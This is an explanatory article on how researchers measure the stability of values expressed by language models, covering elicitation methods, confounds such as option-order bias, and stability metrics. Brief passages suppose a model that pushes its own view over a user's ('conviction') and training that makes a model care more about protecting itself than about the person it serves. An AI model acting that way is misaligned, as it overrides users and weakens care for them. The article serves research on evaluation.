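# Measuring value stability in deployed language models: metrics, experimental design and ablation practice

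## What value stability means and what can disturb it

Value stability is the degree to which the values a language model expresses stay the same when something that should not matter changes, such as the topic of a conversation, the provider's serving setup or later training on unrelated data. Researchers measure it by questioning a model under two or more conditions and comparing the answers. The idea comes partly from psychology, where researchers track whether people keep their priorities over the years, and partly from machine learning research on robustness. Measuring stability is useful because developers test a model's values under a few conditions, but people use the model under many others.

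Suppose a woman wants to leave the family business to study music, against her parents' wishes. When she asks a model for advice, it tells her the decision is hers. When she gives the same model access to her email and tells it to deal with her parents' latest message, it drafts a reply in which she agrees to stay another year. The model put her autonomy first only when it was advising her, which raises the question of whether its values changed between the two tasks.

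*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) is a test built around differences of this kind, with 224 short scenarios that each have two defensible options and no correct answer. There is one scenario for each combination of seven themes (such as family and work), eight narrow values (such as autonomy) and four roles (advising a person, acting as an agent, choosing on someone's behalf, and judging what somebody else did). Changing the role from adviser to agent therefore also changes the story, which may account for part of any difference. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026) avoids that problem by using identical items twice, once as multiple-choice questions and once as tasks for an agent to carry out, but the answer format then changes along with the role.

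### Expressed values

Neither design can show whether the model "really" cares less about autonomy when it acts, but neither needs to, because an expressed value is a priority or stance that a researcher infers from a model's answers or choices, with no claim about an inner state. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) makes nearly the same distinction. It treats values as hidden positions underlying a model's responses, and observes the stance of each response (support, neutral or oppose) to a question such as whether a country should stop immigration. It then defines the model's value on a topic as the average probability of each stance over many questions and responses. Factual questions, such as what the current immigration rate is, would not work because a correct answer involves no stance.

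The value a model expresses also depends on how it is elicited, including the question, the answer format and the scoring rule. *STONIC* (2026) presents models with the same situations in several formats and treats ratings, choices and generated text as separate kinds of evidence that are not simply interchangeable. If a model rates independence highly on a questionnaire but then drafts a deferential email, calling the difference instability requires an argument that the questionnaire and the email task measure the same thing.

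Many studies take their list of values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. His *Basic Human Values* defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, differ in importance and guide people's lives. It lists ten: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence (the welfare of people close to oneself) and universalism (the welfare of all people and of nature). Some of these conflict. Seeking success for oneself, for instance, tends to get in the way of helping others, and the woman in the example has to choose between self-direction and tradition. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) describes the 40-item Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ-40), which measures all ten values. Each item is a short portrait of a person, with lines such as "It is important to her to have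 a good time" for hedonism. Respondents rate how similar the person is to them, from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". Some respondents give high ratings to everything, so GESIS, a German social science institute, advises users of a 21-item version to subtract each respondent's average rating, which gives the priority of each value relative to the others.

The questionnaire's portraits deliberately name no setting because Schwartz conceives of basic values as holding across settings, though he allows that a person's priorities at work or at home may vary around the general ones. Anyone who gives the questionnaire to a person assumes that an earlier chat about something else will not overturn the answers. With a language model, that assumption has to be tested.

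### A quantity, a change and a tolerance

People call a coffee machine robust and leave it at that. The philosophers Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, argue that for machine learning such a statement is unfinished. Robustness, in their account, relates a target (the thing that should hold steady) to a modifier (the thing that varies), over a limited range of variation and up to a set tolerance. Their definition carries over to values almost unchanged. Let $V$ be the expressed value under a baseline condition, $V_m$ the same quantity after a change $m$, $D$ the set of changes under study, $d$ a measure of distance and $\alpha$ the tolerance. The value is stable if

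$$d(V, V_m) \le \alpha \quad \text{for every } m \text{ in } D.$$

Suppose a model picks the autonomy option in 14 of 20 scenarios as an adviser and in 11 of 20 as an agent. Its share falls from 0.70 to 0.55, so the model is stable under this change of role if the tolerance is 0.20, but not if it is 0.10. This result doesn't show whether the model is stable under a change of language. The conclusion can also depend on the quantity measured. Didenko and colleagues define stability by the order of models. If every model's share drops by 0.15 between the two roles, their order stays the same and the test counts as stable, even though every model now picks the autonomy option less often. A claim that a model is stable is therefore incomplete without the measured quantity, the change and the tolerance.

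The right tolerance depends on the use. Freiesleben and Grote would allow much less movement in a model that supports clinical decisions than in one that detects emails from fraudulent academic publishers. The test also sets a limit. With 20 scenarios, one different answer moves the share by 0.05, so a tolerance of 0.03 allows no net change. Repeated runs of the same test also usually differ a little, even when nothing of interest has changed. This difference is the noise floor, and no experiment can check a tolerance below it.

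Two details of the definition are easy to overlook in practice. First, it covers *every* change in the set, and one conversation topic can do great damage even when the average score across topics is good. Second, it is causal, which means the experimenter sets the condition and holds the rest fixed. Comparing logged conversations about chess with logged conversations about divorce doesn't meet this requirement, because different people hold those conversations and ask different things.

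### Wanted and unwanted change

The formula does not specify which changes should leave values unaffected, so someone has to decide. *Stick to your Role!* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2024), an early study of value stability in 21 models, provides two contrasting cases. A model's expressed values should move towards Gandalf's if a user tells it to play Gandalf, but they should not move because the conversation before the questionnaire was about chess. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, provides a more everyday example. The models avoid swearing by default, but a request to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly overrides that default. A test that counted the swearing as instability would penalise the model for following instructions.

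Whether a change in a model's values is desirable depends on the product. Kovač and colleagues point out that simulating a varied population requires models to take on different values, while an assistant that could be misused might be safer if its values stayed the same even when it was told to adopt a persona.

Many shifts in a model's values are hard to classify as wanted or unwanted. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) studies the effect of deployment context, the overall task a model is performing when it makes a value-dependent choice: writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video script. The paper distinguishes a change of context from assigning a persona, because nobody has told the model to be someone else, and from rewording or reordering the question, because the task itself is new. There is a good case for calling the resulting shifts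 unwanted, since a pupil who wants help with an essay has not asked for a different ranking of countries. But the video script is written in the first person, in the voice of the user who will deliver it, which is close to a persona. Reasonable people will classify such cases differently, so a study should fix its classification before anyone sees the results.

A model that revises its answer because a user has made a good point is acting as a thoughtful adviser would, but one that revises it because the user already leans that way is not. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) examines the second situation with 220 contested questions, in prompts that state the user's lean and ask for help thinking the matter through. It describes two extremes. In "compliance", the model adopts the user's view, and the user leaves more confident without having met a new consideration. In "conviction", the model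 asserts its own view regardless, and that view displaces the user's. A stability test that varied only the user's lean would give a perfect score to a model at the conviction extreme.

A developer may want that firmness for some values. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's statement of the values it intends for its model Claude, Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer good judgement to fixed rules. But they want Claude to keep its disposition not to undermine human oversight when people try to argue it into harmful behaviour, even when Claude is confident in its own reasoning. A persuasive argument is therefore a legitimate reason to change some of a model's values but not others.

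A faulty model can look steadier than a stubborn one. In *GYROval*, a check of the wording identified which option raises the score in 141 scenarios, and in 129 of them it was the second. A model that always picked the second option because of a fault would score high on those scenarios, and would do so in any language and at any sampling temperature (the setting that controls randomness in a model's output). Didenko and colleagues themselves warn that reproducible output does not guarantee a valid measurement, and that a response habit can pass for a coherent set of values. A model that answered every question neutrally would be just as steady. Freiesleben and Grote call robustness trivial when the modifier has no effect on the target under any intervention.

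The remedy is to include at least one change that *should* alter the answers. If a model gives the same ratings when playing Gandalf as when playing a villain, its consistency after a chat about chess is little evidence of stable values. Swapping the order of the options is an even easier test. A model that responds to the content will now choose the other position, while the faulty model's score on those 141 scenarios drops from 129 to 12.

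### Three sources of change

Context is everything in the model's input besides the test item, such as a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), an assigned role or earlier conversation. It doesn't change the model's weights (the numbers set by training), and its effect normally ends when the context is removed. Context is the easiest source of disturbance to study because an experimenter can add or remove a piece of it and repeat the test as often as the budget allows.

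Changes to the served model are harder to study. Most users reach a model through an endpoint, the address at which a provider serves it, and the provider can change the model or its setup without changing the name. It might install new weights, edit a hidden system prompt or store the weights at lower numerical precision to save money. Kovač and colleagues sensibly treat 16-bit and 4-bit versions of the same Mixtral models as separate test subjects, but a customer may never learn which version is answering. An outsider cannot control these conditions and can only repeat the measurements, which can show that something changed but will seldom show what it was.

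Training changes a model's weights, so its effects can appear in any context. Some of these effects are intended, but side effects can also arise in situations very different from the training data. Askell and Carlsmith report that training Claude on even quite narrow behaviour often has broad effects. They worry, for example, that training it to follow a rule of recommending professional help in every emotional conversation could teach it to care more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to.

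In practice, these sources of disturbance overlap. An outside user may see a round of training only as an update to an endpoint, and training can make a model more or less sensitive to context. To isolate the effect of one source, an experiment has to hold the other two fixed.

### How training moves a model

After training a model on a large body of text, developers usually train it further in two stages. The first, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), teaches the model to imitate example responses by raising the probability of the given response to each instruction. If the examples express a stance on immigration, the model can learn that stance along with their style. The second stage, preference optimisation, uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and makes responses like the preferred one more likely. A pair carries information about values only if its responses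 differ in the values they express, and not just in something like politeness. This difference in values is known as the value gap.

Preference optimisation can change a model a great deal, so several methods keep it close to a reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model. As Bhatia and colleagues explain, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) first trains a separate reward model to score responses. It then trains the language model to earn high scores, minus a penalty for departing from the reference model. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Suppose there are only two possible replies, one supportive and one neutral, and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. A new model that gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 has a KL divergence of about 0.02 from the reference model. At 0.9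 and 0.1, the change in probability is four times as large, but the divergence is about 0.37, roughly eighteen times as large. A coefficient, usually written β, sets how heavily the penalty counts against the reward.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) removes the separate reward model but still compares the new model's probabilities with the reference model's. Simple preference optimisation (SimPO) drops the reference model too, so its objective has no explicit term that keeps the new model close to its starting point. The KL penalty applies to any shift in the probabilities of responses, including a harmless change of tone, so it does not protect values specifically. It also acts on the prompts in the training run, so a model could stay close to its reference on those prompts and still answer differently on others.

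To find out what the penalty contributes, a researcher would run an ablation, which removes or replaces one part of a method and keeps the rest. Didenko and colleagues describe a simple one by Zheng and colleagues, which concerns multiple-choice tests of knowledge and is useful here only for its method. Models tend to choose certain answers too often, and the bias could come from the letter in front of an option or from the option's place in the list. Zheng and colleagues moved the letters to different positions in one version and removed them in another. Removing the letters also changed how the model was scored, because the experimenters then had to use the probability it gave to the text of each option.

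Training ablations also need to account for the training seed, a number that determines a run's random choices, such as the order of the data. The five seeds in the study by Kovač and colleagues instead vary the test, for instance the order of the suggested answers, and leave the weights unchanged. Suppose that training with the KL penalty shifts a model's autonomy score by 0.12, and training without it shifts the score by 0.18. If a new seed alone can move the result by 0.05, a gap of 0.06 from one run of each kind is weak evidence that the penalty made any difference.

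## Choosing questions and tasks that reveal a model's values

All of these experiments need a way to infer a model's values from its output. Researchers mostly use four methods. They give the model a questionnaire, make it choose between two defensible actions, have a second language model (a judge) score its free-text answers, or observe how it carries out a task that doesn't mention values. The choice matters because a model can rank the same ten values quite differently depending on the method.

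### Questionnaires

Questionnaires take the least computation of any method. For the PVQ-40, a researcher has the model rate the 40 portraits one at a time, averages the ratings for each value and subtracts the model's overall average from each result. *STONIC* caps each answer at 32 tokens (word fragments), so a full run produces at most 1,280 tokens.

Unfortunately, a rating reflects the model's habits with rating scales as well as the content of the item. Psychologists detect such habits with reverse-keyed items. On a neuroticism scale, an anxious person agrees with "I worry about things" (forward-keyed) and disagrees with "I keep my cool" (reverse-keyed), while someone who agrees with everything agrees with both. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, applied this idea to 56 models and 29 measures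 of personality and risk-taking. They write respondent $i$'s answer to item $j$ as

$$x_{ij} = m + k_j(\theta_i - m) + b_i + \varepsilon_{ij},$$

where $m$ is the midpoint of the scale, $k_j$ is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one, $\theta_i$ is the trait, $b_i$ is the respondent's bias towards one end of the scale and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is noise. If $F$ and $R$ are the respondent's average answers to forward- and reverse-keyed items, the two quantities of interest are

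$$\hat\theta = m + \tfrac{1}{2}(F - R), \qquad \hat b = \tfrac{1}{2}(F + R) - m.$$

On a scale from 1 to 5, a model that averages 4 on both forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items has a trait estimate of 3 (the midpoint) and a bias of +1. A test with only forward-keyed items would have made it look fairly neurotic.

If traits drive the answers, averages on forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items should be negatively correlated. On five personality scales, the correlations ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 among 20,993 people, but from +0.61 to +0.81 among the 56 models. Meyer and colleagues estimate that bias accounts for 81–90% of the variation between models on these scales, compared with 9–16% between people. The models' correlations stayed positive after excluding five models that gave the same number to every item. Proprietary models showed less bias than open ones, though their correlations were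 also positive.

This study did not cover values, and the PVQ-40 is partly protected against the problem. Subtracting the model's average rating cancels a uniform tendency to agree, because $b$ contributes equally to every value's score. It does not cancel a tendency to approve of whatever sounds kind. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, found that models can usually tell which value or trait a questionnaire item measures, which would make it easy for them to act on such a tendency. Models' average recognition scores, out of a maximum of 1, were between 0.69 and 0.83 on four questionnaires but 0.09 on realistic replies to everyday requests. When the researchers reworded the questionnaires to hide their purpose, answers about the same personality trait became much less consistent. The drop for the PVQ-40 was smaller and statistically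 inconclusive.

Reverse-keyed items also make scoring mistakes easy. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) corrects an earlier audit in which the human answers to 13 such items were already reversed in the data file but the models' answers were not. The mismatch roughly doubled the apparent difference between humans and models on those items.

### Forced choices

In a forced choice, every option requires the model to give up something of value, so it has less room to give an answer that just makes it look good. In one of the 1,360 everyday dilemmas in the DailyDilemmas dataset, a woman called Emma must decide whether to disclose her health status publicly. The dataset links disclosure to honesty, courage and empathy, among other values, and silence to independence and privacy. The model replies only "Action 1" or "Action 2", and the simplest score for privacy is the share of relevant dilemmas in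 which it picks the action linked to privacy.

Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, use a more elaborate score based on TrueSkill, an algorithm that rates players in team video games. Every value starts with 25 points. Values on the chosen side gain points and those on the other side lose them, and the changes are larger when the result is unexpected. But the algorithm adds up the strengths of a team's members, so it rates an action with five labels as more likely to be chosen than one with two. In the paper's worked example, a choice of five labels over two moves each value by 0.013 points, and a later choice of three labels over four moves each by about 4.5. A value's score therefore depends partly on how many other labels accompany it.

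Forced choices can also create a preference that the model would not otherwise express. Didenko and colleagues mention a spot check of GPT-4 on another benchmark, CDEval, in which five of six free-text answers were balanced between the two options.

The best-documented fault is option-order bias, the preference for a particular letter or position. *STONIC* found it in all 18 model configurations (models with fixed settings) that had enough valid data. Ten leaned towards option A and eight leaned away from it, so no single correction would work for all 18. Telling the model that the order is random does not remove the bias, according to the studies that Didenko and colleagues review. In one of those studies, GPT-4 picked the same position up to 92% of the time.

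The standard remedy for position bias is counterbalancing, or asking every question twice with the options swapped. Suppose a model would choose autonomy 60% of the time on content alone, but whichever option comes first gets an extra 10 percentage points. It will choose autonomy 70% of the time when that option is first and 50% when it is second, and the average of the two is the original 60%. A fixed order, like GYROval's, halves the number of requests but leaves the bias in the score.

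Swapping the order also shows which choices stay the same in both orders. If a model picks autonomy in both orders for 30 of 100 scenarios, picks tradition in both for 10 and changes its answer with the order in the other 60, its net preference for autonomy is (30 − 10)/100 = 0.20. Dropping the 60 inconsistent scenarios would raise this to 0.50 and make a weak preference look strong. *STONIC* therefore counts them as zeros when it compares a model's own answers with prewritten ones.

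Counterbalancing doubles the cost of a two-option test, but it's usually a better use of money than repeating the same question. Wang and colleagues, cited by Didenko and colleagues, tested this with models that judge the quality of other models' answers, so their results are evidence about method, not about values. For the same cost, swapping the order of the answers instead of adding more repeats raised GPT-4's agreement with people from 60.9% to 62.5%, and ChatGPT's from 55.6% to 58.7%.

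### Free-text answers and their judges

Free text is closer to what most users see. In one of Nair and Wang's scenarios, a friend who often stays over has been eating the user's food without asking. The model must write a set number of arguments about whether to confront the friend, starting with those that reflect its own priorities. One model wrote that confronting the friend "upholds your right to set limits and maintain your own autonomy". GPT-4o, the judge, tagged this argument with values such as personal autonomy and respect for property. Values that tend to appear earlier in a model's answers score higher. A value that first appears in the second of ten arguments has a position of 0.2 in that answer.

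This method takes more compute and human labour. *STONIC* allows 512 tokens for a free-text answer and 16 for a rating, and a judge then has to process every answer. Researchers also need people to label a sample of the texts, because the choice of judge can change the result. *STONIC* ran five scoring systems on the same answers. One found no value in 47% of them, while another found two or more in 96%. Human labels are imperfect too. Three annotators who labelled 200 of the answers reached only moderate agreement (a kappa of 0.415, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

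Judges give steadier scores when they compare texts than when they rate them one at a time. Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026), in *VALUEFLOW*, tested this with 10,000 texts for each of Schwartz's values. Several models first rated how strongly each text supported or opposed a value, from −10 to +10. In the alternative method, a model ranked small sets of texts, mostly pairs, by how strongly they expressed the value. The researchers then converted the rankings into scores with the Plackett–Luce model. For two texts with strengths $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, it gives the probability that the first ranks higher as

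$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{\theta_1}}{e^{\theta_1} + e^{\theta_2}}.$$

| Measure | Rating | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Variance between judges | 12.6 | 2.1 |
| Rate at which judges disagree on support or opposition | 48% | 29% |
| Average change in score when the prompt is reworded | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Agreement with human labels on which of two texts scores higher | 77.4% | 84.2% |

Ranking helps because judges often agree on the order of texts even when they use the rating scale differently. Suppose one judge rates two texts 6 and 3, and a stricter judge rates them 2 and −1. They disagree about whether the second text supports the value, but both put the first text higher. Some of the improvement may also come from averaging, since each text appears in several rankings.

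Researchers studying stability have to rank a model's answers from before and after a change together, or have the judge compare all of them with a fixed set of reference texts, as Kim and colleagues do. If they rank the two sets separately, the rankings will not show a shift that affects every answer equally.

### Behaviour in tasks

A task can reveal a model's values without a direct question about them. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality, and paired each questionnaire with a practical task. The sexism questionnaire asks for agreement with statements such as "Women are too easily offended." In the matching task, the model writes a reference letter for a student called Kelly, and the researchers compare how often stereotyped words appear in letters for women and for men.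 In the racism task, users who differ only in race ask where to live in a city, and the score reflects how much better off the neighbourhoods recommended to white users are than those recommended to other users.

The correlations between questionnaire scores and behavior on the tasks were weakly positive at best. For sexism and racism they were negative, so models that looked less prejudiced on the questionnaire tended to behave worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for instance, had a low sexism score but filled its letters for women with words about warmth and generosity. Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt questionnaire items may trigger a model's safety training while a request for a letter does not. Kovač and colleagues also found only a weak link between questionnaire answers and donations.

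Writing questions specifically for language models may not solve the problem. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports a similar gap. Its behavioural prompts include ordinary requests, such as one for a Mother's Day card.

Tasks have weaknesses too, so when a task and a questionnaire give different results, the questionnaire is not necessarily at fault. Jung and colleagues used only one task per questionnaire, and a count of stereotyped words is a narrow measure of sexism. Each task needs its own scoring scheme, and tests of agents also need a simulated environment with working tools. The results can also be hard to interpret. If an agent fails to send a message defending the woman's decision to study music, it may have put her parents' wishes first, or it may have failed to operate the email program.

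### How far the methods agree

One case from *STONIC* shows how much a model's answers can differ between question formats. GLM-4.7 responded to a situation involving a divorce in three formats. When it rated five prewritten responses separately, it scored one about personal growth and a support network highest. When it chose between pairs of those responses, a different one won all eight of its comparisons. When it answered in its own words, it recommended a divorce lawyer and a plan.

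*STONIC* put 5,144 situations like this one to 35 model configurations in all three ways. It also gave them the PVQ-40, whose portraits have no counterpart among the situations, for a total of 27,944 requests per configuration. Song and colleagues compared eight open models' PVQ-40 profiles with the probabilities the models assigned to prewritten replies to real requests. In an earlier study, 681 people had rated how well these replies matched their own thinking, which let researchers link the replies to particular values. This design needs no judge. The table gives the typical correlation between a model's rankings of the ten Schwartz values under two different methods.

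| Methods compared | Source | Models or configurations | Typical rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PVQ-40 and the shorter PVQ-21 | Song and colleagues | 8 | 0.74 |
| Ratings and choices | *STONIC* | 17 | 0.73 |
| Choices and free text | *STONIC* | 23 | 0.50 |
| Ratings and free text | *STONIC* | 18 | 0.44 |
| PVQ-40 and reply probabilities | Song and colleagues | 8 | 0.31 |
| PVQ-40 and free text | *STONIC* | 14 | 0.04 |

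The last figure (0.037 before rounding) is a median, and individual configurations ranged from −0.18 to 0.46. Answer format is not the only possible explanation for the mismatch between the questionnaire and free-text results, because the topics and scoring changed too. For example, universalism ranked second on the questionnaire and ninth in free text, but the scorer detected it in only 4.5% of the free-text answers, where it was nearly always presented favourably. Everyday dilemmas may give a model few reasons to bring up nature or the welfare of strangers.

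*STONIC* allows scores from different methods to be pooled into one profile only under strict conditions. Each method must first be reliable and yield usable data for at least 80% of the items, and for at least 80 situations, in each of four collections of situations. The values found with one method must then match those found with another on the same situation better than on a randomly chosen one. This match must hold after correction for multiple tests, appear in at least three of the four collections, and not reverse when any one collection is left out. The scorer found values in too few texts for any configuration to pass, so *STONIC* reports the profiles separately. The estimated match between ratings and free text was small but positive in all 18 configurations where it could be calculated.

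Ratings and choices match better when researchers ignore value labels and check only whether a model chooses the option it rated higher. Ten of the 17 configurations with usable data met every criterion on this test, and the median configuration among them chose the higher-rated option about 73% of the time.

The length of an answer also matters. Nair and Wang compared one-word choices with answers containing 5, 10 or 20 arguments in five families of models, all under 10 billion parameters. The value orderings from short and long answers correlated only weakly. The orderings from answers with 10 and 20 arguments agreed with each other more than either did with the ordering from answers with 5. However, the comparison between short and long answers doesn't isolate length, because Nair and Wang scored the short answers with TrueSkill and the long ones by argument order. They also told the model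 to reveal its preferences in the long prompt but only asked for a decision in the short one.

For a study of stability, it matters most whether two methods detect the same *change*. Song and colleagues compared four models before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Both the questionnaire profiles and the reply probabilities shifted, but the two patterns of change were unrelated (an average cosine similarity of −0.10, where 1 means the same pattern and −1 the opposite). Using only the questionnaire would have misled researchers about which values the training had changed in everyday replies.

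### Reliability and validity

A measurement is reliable if it gives the same result when repeated, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond Value Benchmarks* how easily a measurement can have one property without the other. They used a Q-sort, in which 35 people and 12 models arranged 140 moral statements by priority in nine columns of fixed size. The top column held only eight statements, so participants could not rate everything highly. Each model did the sort ten times at each of two temperatures.

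Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B each produced perfectly correlated sorts across runs. Gemini-2.5-Pro's sorts had a correlation of 0.997 between runs at temperature zero, but the structure of its priorities was very different from the human one (a similarity of 0.065, where 1 is a perfect match). GPT-5.1 was much less repeatable, with a correlation of 0.473, but more similar to people, with a similarity of 0.372.

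The structural scores are hard to interpret when a model's sorts barely vary, because Zheng and colleagues derive its value structure from the differences between repeated sorts. The two Qwen models had no such differences, so their structure was undefined rather than unlike the human one. Gemini-2.5-Pro was nearly constant, and its structure comes from a few small fluctuations, so its low score may partly be a product of the method. A simpler comparison avoids this problem by correlating each model's average ordering with the closest of three viewpoints found among the people. The highest correlation for any model at either temperature was 0.33 and the median was 0.14, so even the models that repeated their sorts perfectly did not closely match human priorities.

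Resemblance to 35 people is only one test of validity, because a model could have consistent priorities that no person shares. Those priorities should still appear in other settings, and rewording the instructions is an early test of this. With GPT-5.1 at temperature zero, the average orderings from two wordings of the same instructions correlated at just 0.10, although this check used only three runs per wording.

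Agreement between a questionnaire's items is also an unreliable guide. Cronbach's alpha is a standard measure of this agreement, with a maximum of 1. In the models Meyer and colleagues tested, it reached 0.85 to 0.96 on scales with few or no reverse-keyed items but fell below zero on balanced scales. The high values arose because the models favoured one end of the response scale regardless of an item's content.

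### The case for questionnaires

Questionnaires are still useful because they take so little compute that a researcher can repeat one under hundreds of conditions, and their standard wording allows comparisons with other models and with large human samples. They also pass some tests of quality. When Jung and colleagues rephrased the items, most models were about as consistent as a group of 150 people. As theory predicts, models that scored higher on sexism also tended to score higher on racism (a correlation of 0.47).

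Questionnaires can be informative when the prompt assigns a persona. Song and colleagues told models to answer as members of various demographic groups, and compared the resulting shifts in values with real differences in the European Social Survey. On the PVQ-40, the shifts had a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the human pattern for people aged 20 to 39 and 0.86 for left-wing people, but only 0.06 for women. The average over eight groups was 0.60 for the questionnaire and −0.03 for the reply probabilities. A questionnaire can therefore show whether a model can reproduce a group's survey answers, which is useful for simulating surveys, but it doesn't establish that the model will express the same values when it adopts the persona in ordinary conversation.

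Reversing the answer scale is an essential check. When the scale was reversed on Jung and colleagues' sexism questionnaire, the share of Qwen 2.5 7B's answers that stayed the same fell to 19%. Song and colleagues ask every question with the scale in both directions and average the results, which adds only 40 requests for the PVQ-40.

### A primary method and a second one to check it

A sensible rule is to use the method within budget that most resembles the model's actual use as the primary one, and to check it with a second method that doesn't share its most likely fault. Both should use the same situations, so that a difference in topic can't explain why their results disagree.

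For an assistant that gives advice, the primary method would be free-text answers compared by a judge, with counterbalanced choices as a good check because they need no judge. For an agent, the primary method would be its behaviour in tasks, again with choices as the check, since a model can make a choice without operating any tools. A training experiment with dozens of saved versions of a model may have to make counterbalanced choices the primary method, using them for every version and free text only for the first and last. A questionnaire should be the primary method only when its answers are themselves of interest, as in a simulated survey. Elsewhere it works best as a quick first pass to find conditions worth testing properly.

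The researcher should decide in advance what counts as agreement between the two methods, then run both before and after the change under study, such as a new role, a long conversation or a round of training. The methods need not rank values the same way, but both should show the same value moving in the same direction by more than the noise floor. If the free-text advice moves away from autonomy but the choices do not change, the researcher can report a shift in the model's written advice, but not a general shift in its expressed values.

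## Turning answers into a stability score

Once a model has answered the same items under several conditions, the researcher must reduce a table of scores to a few numbers, and the choice of formula can determine whether the model's values count as stable. Suppose three models choose the autonomy option in 50%, 60% and 70% of scenarios as advisers, and in 70%, 80% and 90% as agents. Their order is unchanged, but every score has risen by 20 percentage points. Three other models score 60%, 61% and 62% as advisers, and 62%, 61% and 60% as agents. Their order has reversed, but no score has changed by more than 2 percentage points.

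| Measure | First three models | Other three models |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-level shift | +0.20 | 0 |
| Rank correlation between the two roles | 1 | −1 |
| Kendall's W | 1 | 0 |
| Root-mean-square change | 0.20 | 0.016 |

The first three models are perfectly stable when scored by order and as unstable as possible when scored by level. The reverse is true of the other three.

### Mean-level shift

Let $s_j$ be model $j$'s score on a value before a change and $s'_j$ its score afterwards. For $J$ models, the mean-level shift is

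$$\Delta = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}(s'_j - s_j).$$

With a single model, this is the difference between its two scores. It measures how far a value has moved and in which direction, but opposite movements cancel out. *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives* (Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a population in which half the people come to care more about benevolence and the other half care less, so the average stays the same even though everyone has changed.

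Centring the scores hides another kind of change. Researchers usually subtract a model's average rating from its PVQ-40 scores, so if the model rates all 40 portraits one point higher after a chat about chess, no value appears to change. If it raises only its ratings of the four benevolence portraits by one point, its overall average rises by 0.1. Benevolence then appears to rise by 0.9 and the other nine values appear to fall by 0.1 each, although the model rated their portraits the same as before.

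Psychologists often divide the shift by the pooled standard deviation of the two sets of scores, which gives an effect size called Cohen's $d$. The 2023 study used it to compare a version of GPT-3.5 with people. Presenting the questionnaire as C++ code instead of a chat changed the model's score for power by 5.86 standard deviations. The largest change in the human studies was 0.53, both for conformity over eight years of early adulthood and for benevolence after people read a text designed to promote it. However, the standard deviation in the human studies comes from differences between people, while the one for GPT-3.5 comes from differences between 50 random orderings of the answer options. If reordering the options changes the model's score only a little, a modest shift produces a very large $d$. The format clearly affected the model's answers, but the comparison with people exaggerates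 the size of the effect.

When a judge supplies the scores, the same judge has to score both conditions, because judges can disagree widely. When Kim and colleagues had different judges rate the same text on a scale from −10 to +10, the ratings spanned 7.1 points on average.

### Rank-order and ipsative stability

Two other measures come from research on how people's values develop. Let $s_{jv}(c)$ be the score of respondent $j$ (a model or a persona) on value $v$ in condition $c$. Rank-order stability for one value and ipsative stability for one respondent are

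$$\text{RO}_v = \operatorname*{mean}_{c \neq c'}\ \operatorname{corr}_j\big[s_{jv}(c),\, s_{jv}(c')\big], \qquad \text{IP}_j = \operatorname*{mean}_{c \neq c'}\ \operatorname{corr}_v\big[s_{jv}(c),\, s_{jv}(c')\big].$$

The two formulas differ only in which scores they correlate. Rank-order stability compares respondents on one value, to see whether model A still scores higher on tradition than model B does. Ipsative stability compares values within one respondent, to see whether model A still scores higher on tradition than on benevolence. For both, the researcher correlates each pair of conditions and averages the results. Some studies correlate the raw scores, and others convert them to ranks first.

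Rank-order stability does not detect a shift that all respondents share, as in the first three models, and it exaggerates trivial changes among respondents with similar scores, as in the other three. It means little with few respondents, because two unrelated orderings of three models are identical one time in six.

Ipsative stability has a related weakness, because a correlation doesn't change when all the scores shrink in proportion. Suppose a model's centred scores are +1.0 for self-direction, 0 for benevolence and −1.0 for tradition, and after a change they are +0.1, 0 and −0.1. The correlation between the two sets of scores is 1, even though the model has lost nearly all of its preference for self-direction over tradition. If the model scored all three values equally after the change, the correlation would be undefined.

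Neither measure is enough on its own to show that a condition had an effect, because measurement error limits how stable even a perfectly stable model can appear. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-5.1's repeated sorts correlated at only 0.473, so an ipsative correlation of 0.47 between two conversation topics would not be evidence that the topic affected that model's answers.

### Kendall's W

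Averaging correlations over pairs of conditions is one way to summarise several rankings. Kendall's coefficient of concordance, W, is another. Suppose a researcher ranks $n$ models in each of $m$ conditions. Let $R_i$ be the sum of model $i$'s ranks and $\bar R$ the average of those sums. Then, if there are no ties,

$$W = \frac{12}{m^2(n^3-n)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(R_i-\bar R)^2.$$

If all the rankings agree, the best model is ranked first every time and the worst is ranked last every time, so the sums are as far apart as possible and W is 1. If the rankings offset each other completely, the sums are equal and W is 0.

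A W of 0 does not represent chance, however. The average rank correlation $\bar\rho$ between pairs of conditions is related to W by

$$\bar\rho = \frac{mW-1}{m-1}.$$

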